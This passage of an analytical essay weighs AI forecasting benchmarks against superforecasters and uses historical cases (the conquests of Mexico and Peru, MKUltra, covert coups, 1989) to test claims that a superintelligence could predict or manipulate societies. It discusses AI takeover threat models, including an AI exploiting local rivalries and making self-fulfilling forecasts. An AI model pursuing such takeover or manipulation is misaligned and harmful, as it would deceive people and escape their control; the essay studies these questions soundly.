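Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance, a forecaster gives it 70%, and it happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 and the market's is 0.4² = 0.16. The adjusted score is the difference, −0.07, which is negative because the forecaster did better than the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. This is like ranking chess players who have never met by their results against shared opponents. GPT-4.5, the best AI on the leaderboard in October 2025, had answered none of the questions given to superforecasters, so it was compared with them by extrapolating through other AI models.

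The leaderboard now converts the results to a scale that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and answering 50% every time scores 50. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to everything that happened and 30% to everything that didn't would score 70, so the index is not the percentage of correct answers.

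### The July 2026 result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, a company that uses several language models to search for information and combines their forecasts. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least this far short of them 41% of the time by chance. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind system had a p-value of 0.14.

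These results are all consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, since a system slightly worse than superforecasters could easily have a p-value of 0.14. The institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, that they may change as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time. The comparison also relies on little human data, since the superforecasters' overall score gives their 57 resolved market questions as much weight as their 521 results on dataset questions.

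In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that three of them had dropped below the superforecasters by mid-April. But by July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. The first two correspond to Brier scores of about 0.0967 and 0.0973, a tiny difference. Both overall scores are much closer to 50, which requires no knowledge, than to the score for perfect foresight.

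The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and Alexander was still citing the July result on 19 November. The institute does not seem to have published the new round by early December.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of different questions by giving humans and AIs the same ones at about the same time. Its FutureEval contests match a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the teams shared 99 questions in spring 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, which answered in the last hour and a half. It also chose the bot team by performance on other questions, so that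 lucky guesses on the shared ones couldn't get a bot onto the team.

For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the Pros gave an 81% chance to an event that happened, the bots would score about −1.2 for giving it 80% and about −20 for giving it 66%.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
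|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points between the teams. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The change since spring was also too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.784).

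The Pros still do slightly better in some comparisons. In spring they beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

Results from live contests are more convincing than earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Most of those claims relied on backtesting, in which an AI "predicts" events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, argues against trusting these results because the AI may have learned the answers in training or found them in a misdated news article. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know what happened does not solve the problem.

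### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects to ForecastBench's human baseline. The company's *Not So Fast* compares the benchmark to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. It says that they worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, though both discussion and updating are essential to their usual method. ForecastBench averaged about eight superforecasters per question, while Good Judgment's own projects typically use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives.

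The objection about teamwork is only partly right, because the superforecasters had a group stage. A reader also told the Forecasting Research Institute that the comparison favours humans, because it compares one AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. That second objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which already combine several models.

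FutureEval is a better answer because its human baseline isn't fixed in 2024 and its Pros can discuss every question. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros were beating the bots by a large margin. About six weeks later, Metaculus published its spring results under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Neither contest properly tests updating, because neither the superforecasters nor the AIs could revise their forecasts for months as news came in. Good Judgment proposes a new competition with continual updates, different time horizons and questions chosen by people with real decisions to make. This would be a fairer test of superforecasters at their best and of AIs, which can reread the news every hour.

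The age of the superforecaster baseline doesn't necessarily favour AI. On market questions, ForecastBench compares each forecaster with the market at the time. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AIs now trade on them, today's AIs face a harder comparison than the superforecasters did.

A new baseline would be hard to interpret because many top forecasters now use AI. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If superforecasters do better in a new round, AI may account for part of the improvement. To find out how close unaided humans are to the limit, the organisers would have to ask some participants to work without AI.

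### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's probability from ten days before the deadline. Some models just repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts were identical to them. Copying the market is a good way to get a high score, but that score reveals little about the model's own ability.

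Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much being given the market price improves models' scores. The benchmark's own test models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. A forecaster who copied every price exactly would score 70.9. The models therefore got nearly all their apparent skill from the price, and would have scored higher by copying it.

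Dominus then compared all 527 forecasters that had enough results with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison used the market price on the day of the deadline, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate than the price the forecasters were given, though Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the older price. The older price was also hard to beat, since 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than someone who copied it.

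Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus thinks the correction can fairly be skipped for these two, because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it already led on market questions, and Dominus's data included many of the same results, so luck could have helped it both times.

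Copying can't fully explain why AI has caught up with humans. The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some referred to them in their reasoning. Dataset questions have no market price to copy, and AIs had matched superforecasters on them by May. In FutureEval, the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, although they could look for prices on similar questions elsewhere.

An AI that copies market prices will do about as well as well-informed humans and no better, because those prices largely reflect human forecasts. If such an AI stopped improving at the human level, its dependence on those forecasts would explain why, so the plateau would not be evidence of a limit on how well anyone could predict society.

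### Why parity fits both views

Parity between AI and human forecasters, like the early tie in persuasion experiments, could mean that humans are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy or that AI is still improving and will surpass them. A period of parity would occur in both cases, so observing it gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

The speed at which AI caught up is slightly more informative. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores were improving by 0.016 a year, which would bring parity in November 2026. They warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close. A later estimate, using the Brier Index, was May 2027. If AI were approaching a limit just above human performance, we might expect its progress to slow as it got close. Instead, it seems to have caught up earlier than both estimates, though within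 their margins of error. Part of the improvement came from better ways of using the models, such as letting them search repeatedly for information.

Scores from after AI reaches parity with superforecasters should separate the two views much better. If AI kept improving by 0.016 a year, its Brier score two years after parity would be about 0.065 against the superforecasters' 0.097, a lead of 0.032. Someone who thinks humans are near the limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, should expect a much smaller lead. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that we will have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

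That may be optimistic. Bots closed most of the gap within a year of the first four Metaculus contests, although their two worst results had come in the last two of those contests, which suggested that they had stopped catching up. A single contest is also too small to reveal a modest lead. If scores vary between questions as much as they did in spring, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point lead would require nearly 300 shared questions.

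Anyone tracking progress on ForecastBench should also compare AIs' Brier Index scores with the superforecasters' score on the same date, not with an older score. Although the superforecasters' forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed, their score on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026 because the pool of questions became harder.

Averaging human and AI forecasts can test whether they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, without requiring a better AI. Suppose a human team and an AI each miss the true probability by 0.1, in independent directions. Each has an expected penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 on top of the irreducible error. When their forecasts are averaged, the errors cancel half the time, so the expected penalty falls to 0.005. If the average did clearly better than both over many questions, that would show that neither had reached the limit. If averaging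 didn't help, they might both be at the limit or be making the same mistakes.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives another reason to expect further progress. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best humans. He now thinks it is close. He notes that AI forecasters still make some mistakes that should be easy to fix, such as failing to read certain webpages. If an AI can tie with humans despite these mistakes, fixing them should give it at least a small lead. This doesn't tell us how large the lead could become.

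### Longer horizons

If AI beat humans on questions about next week, that would not show that it can predict much further ahead than they can. If humans are already near the limit of how far ahead events can be predicted, AI's lead should shrink quickly as the horizon grows, until neither does better than the base rate. If humans are far from that limit, AI should stay accurate for longer. For example, it might forecast events a year away as well as superforecasters forecast events six months away.

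Even a very good forecaster may have no advantage at very short or very long horizons. Everyone can predict that a stable government will survive until tomorrow, and perhaps nobody can predict who will lead it in 50 years. Comparisons are therefore most useful at horizons between these extremes. ForecastBench is well designed for this because it asks the same dataset question about several dates, but most of the questions that have resolved so far had short horizons. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts will not resolve until July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts will not resolve until 2034. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that asking about the future and waiting for the answers is the ideal test, but it is slow.

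### Rare upheavals

Revolutions, coups and financial crashes matter more to the unpredictability claim than most benchmark questions do, but skill at predicting them barely improves an ordinary Brier score. Suppose researchers ask about 1,000 cases, each covering one country for one year, and 10 of them contain a coup. A forecaster who gives every case a 1% chance will score 0.0099. A better forecaster identifies 50 dangerous cases, gives each a 15% chance, and gives the other 950 about 0.26%. If these probabilities are right, the 50 dangerous cases will contain 7.5 of the 10 coups on average, yet the second forecaster's expected score is 0.0089, only 0.001 better.

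A more revealing test would be to ask each forecaster for the 50 cases most likely to contain a coup, then count how many did. Supporters of the unpredictability claim should expect the AI's list to be about as good as one from skilled humans. Their opponents should expect the AI's list to contain clearly more coups, or to be just as good but made much earlier. The test would have to cover many countries and years, because a single correct warning could easily be luck.

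Progress in AI itself has often surprised forecasters. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI went on to solve one. The July post on his blog says that AI experts have predicted the field better than superforecasters have. If so, superforecasters had not reached the limit of what can be predicted on this subject. But it is always possible to find some people who turned out to be right, so the experts' record is convincing only if they were chosen before the results were known.

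### Against markets

Markets are a harder test than individual forecasters because they combine what many people know, and anyone who finds a mistake can profit from correcting it. If humans are near the limit of what can be predicted, AI may find small errors in neglected markets but should have no lasting advantage in large ones. If much more can be predicted, better AIs should keep finding errors even in prices that many skilled people watch.

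Stories about trading profits don't settle whether AIs forecast better than superforecasters. Alexander's July post describes a startup founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. An AI can check hundreds of small markets a week, so it could make money by finding obvious errors faster than people can, without being better than a superforecaster on any one question. The founder doesn't expect to repeat this result, because the AI has already taken most of the easy money and competitors now have similar systems. People whose AIs lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

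The Financial Times tested how well an AI could forecast decisions about American interest rates. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters were correctly certain of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market put the chance at just over 90%. But if the market's figure was 92%, their Brier score on that question was better by only 0.0064, and one correct bold forecast is little evidence of skill.

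AIs that trade in prediction markets also change the prices they are trying to beat. If they trade until the market reflects everything they know, none of them will beat it, even if they have become far better forecasters than humans. Researchers should therefore check whether markets are becoming more accurate on comparable questions, and keep a group of human forecasters who can't see the prices.

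### From forecasting to manipulation

A large AI lead in forecasting across many kinds of social event would refute the unpredictability claim. It would also weaken the argument that nobody could manipulate a society because nobody can foresee what it will do. But it would be only weak evidence for the manipulation claim, because an AI can be very good at predicting what people will do without being able to change it.

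Some of the skills that make AI good at forecasting have little to do with influence. De Neufville says AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do, and mentions a bot that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question. Reading those results helps the bot predict who will take office, but not persuade a minister who distrusts it. Someone who expects AI to become a brilliant forecaster but thinks many people will still be able to resist its influence would predict the same lead over human forecasters as someone who believes the manipulation claim. We would learn more from conditional forecasts, especially forecasts of the effects of the AI's own actions.

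Forecasting and influence may become harder to separate as more people rely on AI forecasts. Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz's remark that nobody can be sure where a person will be tomorrow without forcing them to be there. An AI could similarly become more accurate by making its predictions come true, for instance if investors abandon a bank because a trusted AI predicts it will fail. Researchers could test for this by publishing a random half of an AI's forecasts and sealing the rest until the outcomes are known. If the published forecasts came true more often than equally confident sealed ones, the AI would be changing events as well as predicting them.

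## What historical cases can and cannot show

Both sides also argue from history. Nobody has seen an AI try to take over a country, but people have conquered empires with small armies, searched for drugs that control behaviour, secretly overthrown foreign governments and failed to foresee revolutions. The stakes in these cases were far higher than in a forecasting contest or an experiment with a £1 bonus. But historians can't rerun them, and people remember some attempts much better than others.

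### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast with about 500 men and 13 horses. Just over two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor Atahualpa and gave orders through him for months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that these conquests make an AI takeover more plausible. He thinks the Spaniards won because their technology and diplomacy were better than their opponents', though not hugely better. They at first knew very little about the places they invaded, and they fought each other along the way. He concludes that an AI would not have to be able to persuade anyone of anything, and might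 only need the advantage in cunning over us that the conquerors had over their enemies.

The argument depends on how much of the Spaniards' success came from diplomacy. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. He would have needed extraordinary persuasive skill to recruit these allies if they had been content, but much less if they already wanted to fight the Aztecs.

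Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans began by attacking him. The anthropologist Ross Hassig estimates in *Xicotencatl* that after several battles Cortés had about 250 Spaniards left, some of them unfit to fight, and about ten wounded horses. Hassig thinks Cortés's defeat was inevitable if the war went on.

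Politics within Tlaxcala saved Cortés. Its two strongest provinces were rivals, and the general leading the war, Xicotencatl the Younger, was heir to one of them. A victory would have strengthened him against Maxixcatl, the king of the other, who favoured peace. Tlaxcala was also losing many soldiers, and its rulers could see how useful Spanish weapons would be against the Aztecs. They ordered Xicotencatl to stop. When he refused, the troops from Maxixcatl's province went home, and he had too few men left to be sure of winning.

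On this account, the divisions Cortés used already existed. Hassig thinks the local rulers used the Spanish troops in their own older struggles and learned too late that Cortés had different plans. They may even have directed him. Soon after allying with Tlaxcala, the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a city that was not on their route but had recently switched its allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the detour. Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the historian Matthew Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* reports the stronger claim that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre and the Spaniards had no part in planning it.

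Other historians give Cortés more credit. *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés* (Grunberg, 2022), a hostile review of the same book, argues that Cortés quickly recognised the resentment within the Aztec empire and deliberately built a policy of alliances on it. He also staged displays of horses and cannon to frighten people who had never seen either. Grunberg's argument is compatible with Hassig's account, because noticing and exploiting a quarrel takes skill even if someone else started it. Cortés also made some divisions worse. In 1521 he had Xicotencatl hanged, supposedly for desertion, which removed an opponent and helped Maxixcatl's province dominate Tlaxcala afterwards.

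In Peru, too, the Spaniards mostly found allies who already had reasons to join them. Kyorlenski (2023), in *The Inca Civil War Rediscovered*, describes how a war of succession from 1527 to 1532 fragmented the Inca empire just before Pizarro arrived. Bravo Guerreira (2003), in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España*, traces the help given to Pizarro by the Cañari and the Chachapoya, two northern peoples whom the Incas had conquered and Atahualpa had recently punished. Near the city of Cuzco, a man named Chilche approached the Spaniards with three Cañari, asked for their captain, and offered to serve him until death. Spanish diplomacy was sometimes so bad that it gave willing allies good reason to turn away. When another chief sent two envoys to offer 300 warriors, Pizarro's officer Hernando de Soto suspected treachery, had the envoys tortured and sent them home mutilated.

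Disease complicates the comparison with AI. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in reply to Kokotajlo's essay that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. In Peru, smallpox probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war. Spanish settlers had therefore accidentally helped to divide the empire before Pizarro reached it.

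In Mexico, the timing supports Kokotajlo. The alliance with Tlaxcala began in September 1519, and smallpox reached central Mexico the following year. It killed Maxixcatl, Cortés's best friend among the Tlaxcalan rulers. It certainly weakened the defenders of Tenochtitlan too, but it can't explain why Tlaxcala first changed sides. Kokotajlo initially conceded that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long history books.

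Someone who believes the manipulation claim can point out that a few hundred Spaniards brought down empires in Mexico and Peru, largely by getting other people to fight for them, and a sceptic can answer that those people had their own reasons to fight. Some conquests of this kind are likely under either view. But the manipulation claim also implies that a good enough manipulator could win over people with no such reasons, and the clearest evidence from Mexico and Peru concerns people who had them. This evidence is somewhat more probable if persuasion works mainly on people who already want roughly what the persuader wants.

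This is little comfort to anyone worried about AI. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that a victorious Mesoamerican city usually taxed the cities it defeated and left them to run their own affairs. The Tlaxcalans therefore expected an ally, or at worst a familiar kind of overlord, while Spain was building an empire that ruled its subjects directly. Their choice was reasonable, but they were wrong about what would follow. People could make the same mistake with an AI that helped them beat their rivals, and the AI could benefit from it without unusual powers of persuasion.

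### MKUltra

The conquerors exploited existing loyalties and hatreds, whereas the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later looked for a way to control people's behaviour regardless of what those people wanted. MKUltra, its best-known programme of this kind, ran from 1953 to 1964. According to the CIA's (1977) prepared statement to the Senate, it was an umbrella for smaller projects, including research on drugs and "behavioral modification". Some of its 149 subprojects studied hypnosis, and some gave drugs such as LSD to people who did not know they were taking part.

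The Rockefeller Commission and the Church Committee, two official inquiries into American intelligence agencies, made parts of the programme public in 1975. They revealed details of the death of Frank Olson, a government scientist the CIA had secretly dosed with LSD. In 1977 the agency found seven more boxes of documents, and the Senate held new hearings.

None of the inquiries found a reliable method of control. At the first US Senate hearing, published as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), Senator Edward Kennedy said the CIA itself acknowledged that the secret drug tests made little scientific sense. The agents who watched the subjects were not qualified observers. A CIA paper on "truth" drugs, which the Senate reprinted, concluded that no drug could force people to tell the truth. Barbiturates sometimes made people talk, but what they said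 could mix facts with fantasy and deception. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, had decided by the early 1970s that such drugs affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful.

Sceptics about manipulation can fairly cite the CIA's MKUltra programme as a serious search for mind control that failed. The CIA had money, secrecy, and access to prisons and hospitals, and it was willing to break the law for more than a decade. If there were a simple way to control human minds, the agency would have had a better chance of finding it than most researchers do.

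MKUltra's failure is weaker evidence than it appears, because breaking ethical rules doesn't make an experiment informative. An agent who slips LSD into a stranger's drink and watches from another room has no comparison group, and may not even know what dose the stranger swallowed. The researchers also concentrated on crude interventions such as drugs, and knew very little about how the brain works. A drug that impairs thinking may make someone easier to confuse but harder to direct. MKUltra did not test what a very capable manipulator could achieve by talking to someone every day for a year.

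Another problem is that the CIA destroyed most of the programme's files in 1973, and the boxes found in 1977 contained mainly financial records. Someone who believes that mind control works can therefore say that the destroyed files recorded the successful experiments. Nobody can check this, but the same reply could be used to defend any claim about the programme, including the claim that it discovered telepathy. Gottlieb's verdict also counts against a secret success, although he might have lied to hide one. The agency's later behaviour is better evidence, because it would have had little need to keep paying spies and bribing officials if it had learned to control people reliably.

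Suppose that people who expect a superintelligence to be able to manipulate anyone gave MKUltra a 90% chance of failing, because its methods were so primitive, and that people who think minds have no such weaknesses gave it a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, so MKUltra's failure barely counts against the manipulation claim. The ratio would be much lower for someone who had expected human scientists of the 1950s to find a way to control minds. At least some people in the CIA wrongly thought this was possible.

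### Covert regime change

During the Cold War, the United States also secretly tried to replace foreign governments by backing coups, plotting assassinations and arming rebels. For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched archives for every such attempt and found 64 between 1947 and 1989. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes her finding that they failed more than 60% of the time.

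O'Rourke's list is a better guide than the conquests to how often steering works, because it includes failures. Describing only the coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 could make the CIA look almost unstoppable.

SoBrief's summary of *Covert Regime Change* gives a success rate of 39% for covert operations (about 25 of the 64) and 66% for open interventions. The comparison is limited because there were only six open interventions, so one different result would have changed their success rate by 17 percentage points. Governments may also choose open invasion when they expect to win easily.

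Even the 39% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the governments would have fallen anyway. Suppose a typical target had a 10% chance of losing power in any given year without American interference. Over three years, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) would have lost power, so the operations would have caused fewer than half of the apparent successes. If the chance was only 2% a year, about 6% would have fallen anyway, and the operations would have caused most of the successes. The CIA may also have picked governments that already looked weak. According to the summary, its successes tended to come in weak states, such as Guatemala and the Dominican Republic.

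The success rate measures whether the target government was replaced, but the planners wanted more than that. O'Rourke found that most operations did not stay secret and that many led to an unforeseen backlash. In Iran, for example, the coup strengthened a friendly monarch, but a revolution 26 years later brought a hostile government to power. We can't know whether that would have happened without the coup. Still, planners have only limited control over a country if they can remove its prime minister but can't predict what it will look like a generation later.

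Supporters of the unpredictability claim can cite this record as evidence that even a superpower with spies, money and weapons can't reliably steer small countries. Opponents can reply that the planners made mistakes a superintelligence would avoid, so the causes of the failures matter. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, lists the usual explanations: political constraints, poor intelligence and the difficulty of working through local allies. It argues that the way American agencies planned operations together also played a key role.

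A superintelligence would probably suffer less than the CIA from poor analysis or quarrels between departments, but it would still depend on local allies with plans of their own unless it could control them too. If historians found that bad planning caused most of the failures, that would favour the view that much better steering is possible, whereas similar failure rates for well-planned and badly planned operations would favour the unpredictability claim. The thesis points towards bad planning as the main cause, but it was written to explain variation among human operations, and even a perfectly organised CIA might have failed half the time.

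Both sides would expect human planners to succeed sometimes and fail often, so the overall failure rate does little to show which view is right. It does count against the cruder beliefs that nobody can deliberately change a country's government and that anyone with enough resources can do it at will.

### The revolutions of 1989

The covert operations show how hard it is to bring down a government on purpose. In 1989, governments across Eastern Europe fell within a few months, which hardly anyone had expected. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes the sequence. Large marches in Hungary that spring pushed a reforming government towards negotiations, and the opposition won Poland's elections in the summer. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Just over a week later, students demonstrated in Prague, and by the end of the month one-party rule in Czechoslovakia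 was over.

East Germans were surprised too. In *Now out of never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran cites a poll taken there a few months after the revolution. Only 5% of respondents said that a year beforehand they had expected a peaceful revolution, while 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People usually exaggerate how much they foresaw, so the share who expected it may have been even lower. The Soviet Union collapsed two years after the revolution, and Berfrois' *The Greatest of Surprises* says that virtually no Western expert, scholar or politician had foreseen that either.

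Kuran's explanation is that people had been hiding what they thought. Someone who hated the government but feared punishment would applaud it in public. Everyone saw the applause and overestimated the government's support, so each secret opponent felt more alone than they were. Once a few people protested openly, others felt safer joining them, and each new protester made it safer for the next.

A small example shows why such a revolt is hard to foresee. Imagine ten people who all privately hate their government. Each will protest once a certain number of people are already protesting:

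0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. Nobody else will join until there are two protesters, so the protest stays at one person and the government looks secure. Now suppose the second person becomes slightly braver, and their threshold falls from 2 to 1. They join the first person, and two protesters are enough for the third person to join. Three are enough for the fourth, and soon all ten are in the street.

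Even if everyone had answered honestly, an opinion poll would have given the same result before and after the change, because all ten people hated the government throughout. A poll about their willingness to protest would also have shown little change, since the average threshold fell only from 4.6 to 4.5.

Before the revolutions of 1989, an observer who could read private opinion could probably have seen that the communist governments were much weaker than they looked, which would have been a large improvement on what the experts believed. Predicting the month, or even the year, of their collapse would have required knowing how brave people would be in circumstances they had never faced, and they may not have known that themselves. It would also have required knowing what a few powerful people would do. The protesters' courage depended partly on whether the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev,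 would send in troops, and a survey of East Germans would not have revealed what he was thinking.

A forecaster with better information could therefore be much more accurate and still be surprised. A government that they correctly gave a 20% chance of collapsing within a year would survive four times out of five.

Large populations may be more predictable than the example suggests, because one unusually brave person matters less in a city of half a million, but only when a society is well away from its tipping point. Close to that point, a small error in measuring people's thresholds can still make the difference between predicting a revolution and predicting none. By the time students marched in Prague, however, anyone following the news from Poland and East Germany had good reason to expect trouble.

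Whether 1989 supports the unpredictability claim depends on what information an AI could obtain. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informers, but it did not prevent or clearly foresee the collapse. Watching people does not always reveal what they think. East Germans hid their opinions from anyone who might be an informer, and officials had reasons not to give their superiors bad news. An AI in which millions of people confided might learn much more, at least until they realised that others could see what they told it.

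The human experts' failure was about equally likely whether or not a superintelligence could have done better, so it is little evidence either way. Success by an AI with access to private opinion would be more informative. Researchers have ways to measure opinions that people are afraid to state. In one method, half the participants get a list of four harmless statements and the other half get the same list plus "I support the president". Participants say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% of people support the president, and nobody has had to reveal their own view. Researchers could run the proposed coup-forecasting test again with revolutions, giving these surveys to the AI but not to the human experts.

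Kuran's theory would benefit from the same test. Hidden opposition is supposed to explain both why a government lasts and why it suddenly falls, and Popper distrusted this kind of flexibility in Adler's theory. The theory becomes testable if someone measures hidden opposition beforehand and uses it to predict which governments are fragile. Asking people afterwards is not reliable enough, because latecomers to a successful revolution tend to say that they had always opposed the old government.

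The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that, except in Poland, the communist establishment collapsed from within rather than being brought down by crowds. He compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that ended in a bank run. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that this underrates the opposition. If Kotkin is right, the best forecaster would have needed to know the private opinions of a few thousand officials more than those of millions of citizens, and the officials' opinions might have been easier to learn.

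The revolutions also illustrate why poor forecasting doesn't rule out steering. In the first version of the example, where only one person protested, a manipulator could have sent one paid protester to join them. Two protesters would have been enough to bring out the next two people and eventually everyone else. The manipulator would not have needed to know the thresholds exactly, because they could have kept adding protesters until the crowd grew on its own. Starting a revolution this way would still fall far short of choosing the next government, and the police could use the same method in reverse by arresting the first protester.

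### Counting the failures

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his conquerors. He argues that three such victories by people from the same small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that there were not many failed attempts. He also says that he predicted a similar case elsewhere from those of Cortés and Pizarro, and then found Afonso de Albuquerque. Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand soldiers at a time.

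That was a real prediction, but not a risky one. He was looking for another successful conqueror, so a failed one could not have counted against him. There were plenty of failures to find:

- Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cuba's governor sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men. Only four are known to have survived.
- Hernando de Soto, who had helped to conquer Peru, took about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States and died there in 1542 without conquering anything.
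- Albuquerque attacked the port of Aden in 1513 and failed to capture it.
- Cortés himself led later expeditions to Honduras and California, where, as Cañizares-Esguerra puts it, "his incompetence shined through".

De Soto's failure is especially hard to explain if experience and cunning produced the victories, because he had more experience of conquest than Pizarro did when Pizarro entered Peru. His failure fits better with the view that the conquerors needed a rich empire with a capital to seize and angry subjects to recruit. But one case can't settle this, and Kokotajlo could reply that the Spaniards still conquered a remarkable share of the places worth conquering.

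How much the successes prove depends on how many people tried. If ten adventurers each had a 30% chance of conquering an empire, we would expect three to succeed. If a thousand each had a 0.3% chance, we would also expect three. The biographies of the three winners might look the same in both cases, even though each attempt was a hundred times as likely to succeed in the first.

Cortés had several narrow escapes. The war with Tlaxcala, the arrival of Narváez's larger army, the flight from Tenochtitlan and the renegotiation of the alliance afterwards could each have ended his campaign. If he had an even chance of surviving each one, his overall chance was 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In a comment on his own essay, Kokotajlo says he vaguely worries that the conquerors were just lucky and that we are seeing a selection effect, though he doesn't find this plausible.

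The same caution applies to the cult leaders and dictators whom people cite as evidence of what a charismatic AI could do. For every demagogue who took over a country, there may have been thousands who never found an audience beyond a bar or a street corner. Selection can also hide successes, because lists of covert operations leave out those that nobody discovered. This may be one reason so many known covert operations were exposed. OpenAI's reports may likewise miss skilful propaganda made with AI.

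### From human manipulators to a superintelligence

Even a complete list of historical cases would contain only human manipulators, so it would give only a rough minimum for what a superintelligence could achieve. A superintelligence with the same resources and in the same position as a successful human manipulator could presumably succeed too, at least sometimes, and it might also succeed where every human has failed.

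"The same position" is an important condition. Cortés could meet rulers face to face, marry his officers into their families and claim to represent a powerful king. An AI would have other advantages, such as talking to millions of people at once, but we can't assume they would make up for everything it lacked.

Human failures can still be informative if we know their causes. When a plot fails because the plotters misunderstood a general's motives, a cleverer plotter might have succeeded. When it fails because the general had already decided to stay loyal and nobody could reach him, more intelligence might not have helped. But historians have to judge these causes after the fact, and defenders of the manipulation claim can always describe a failure as a mistake. It would be better to compare manipulators with different levels of skill.

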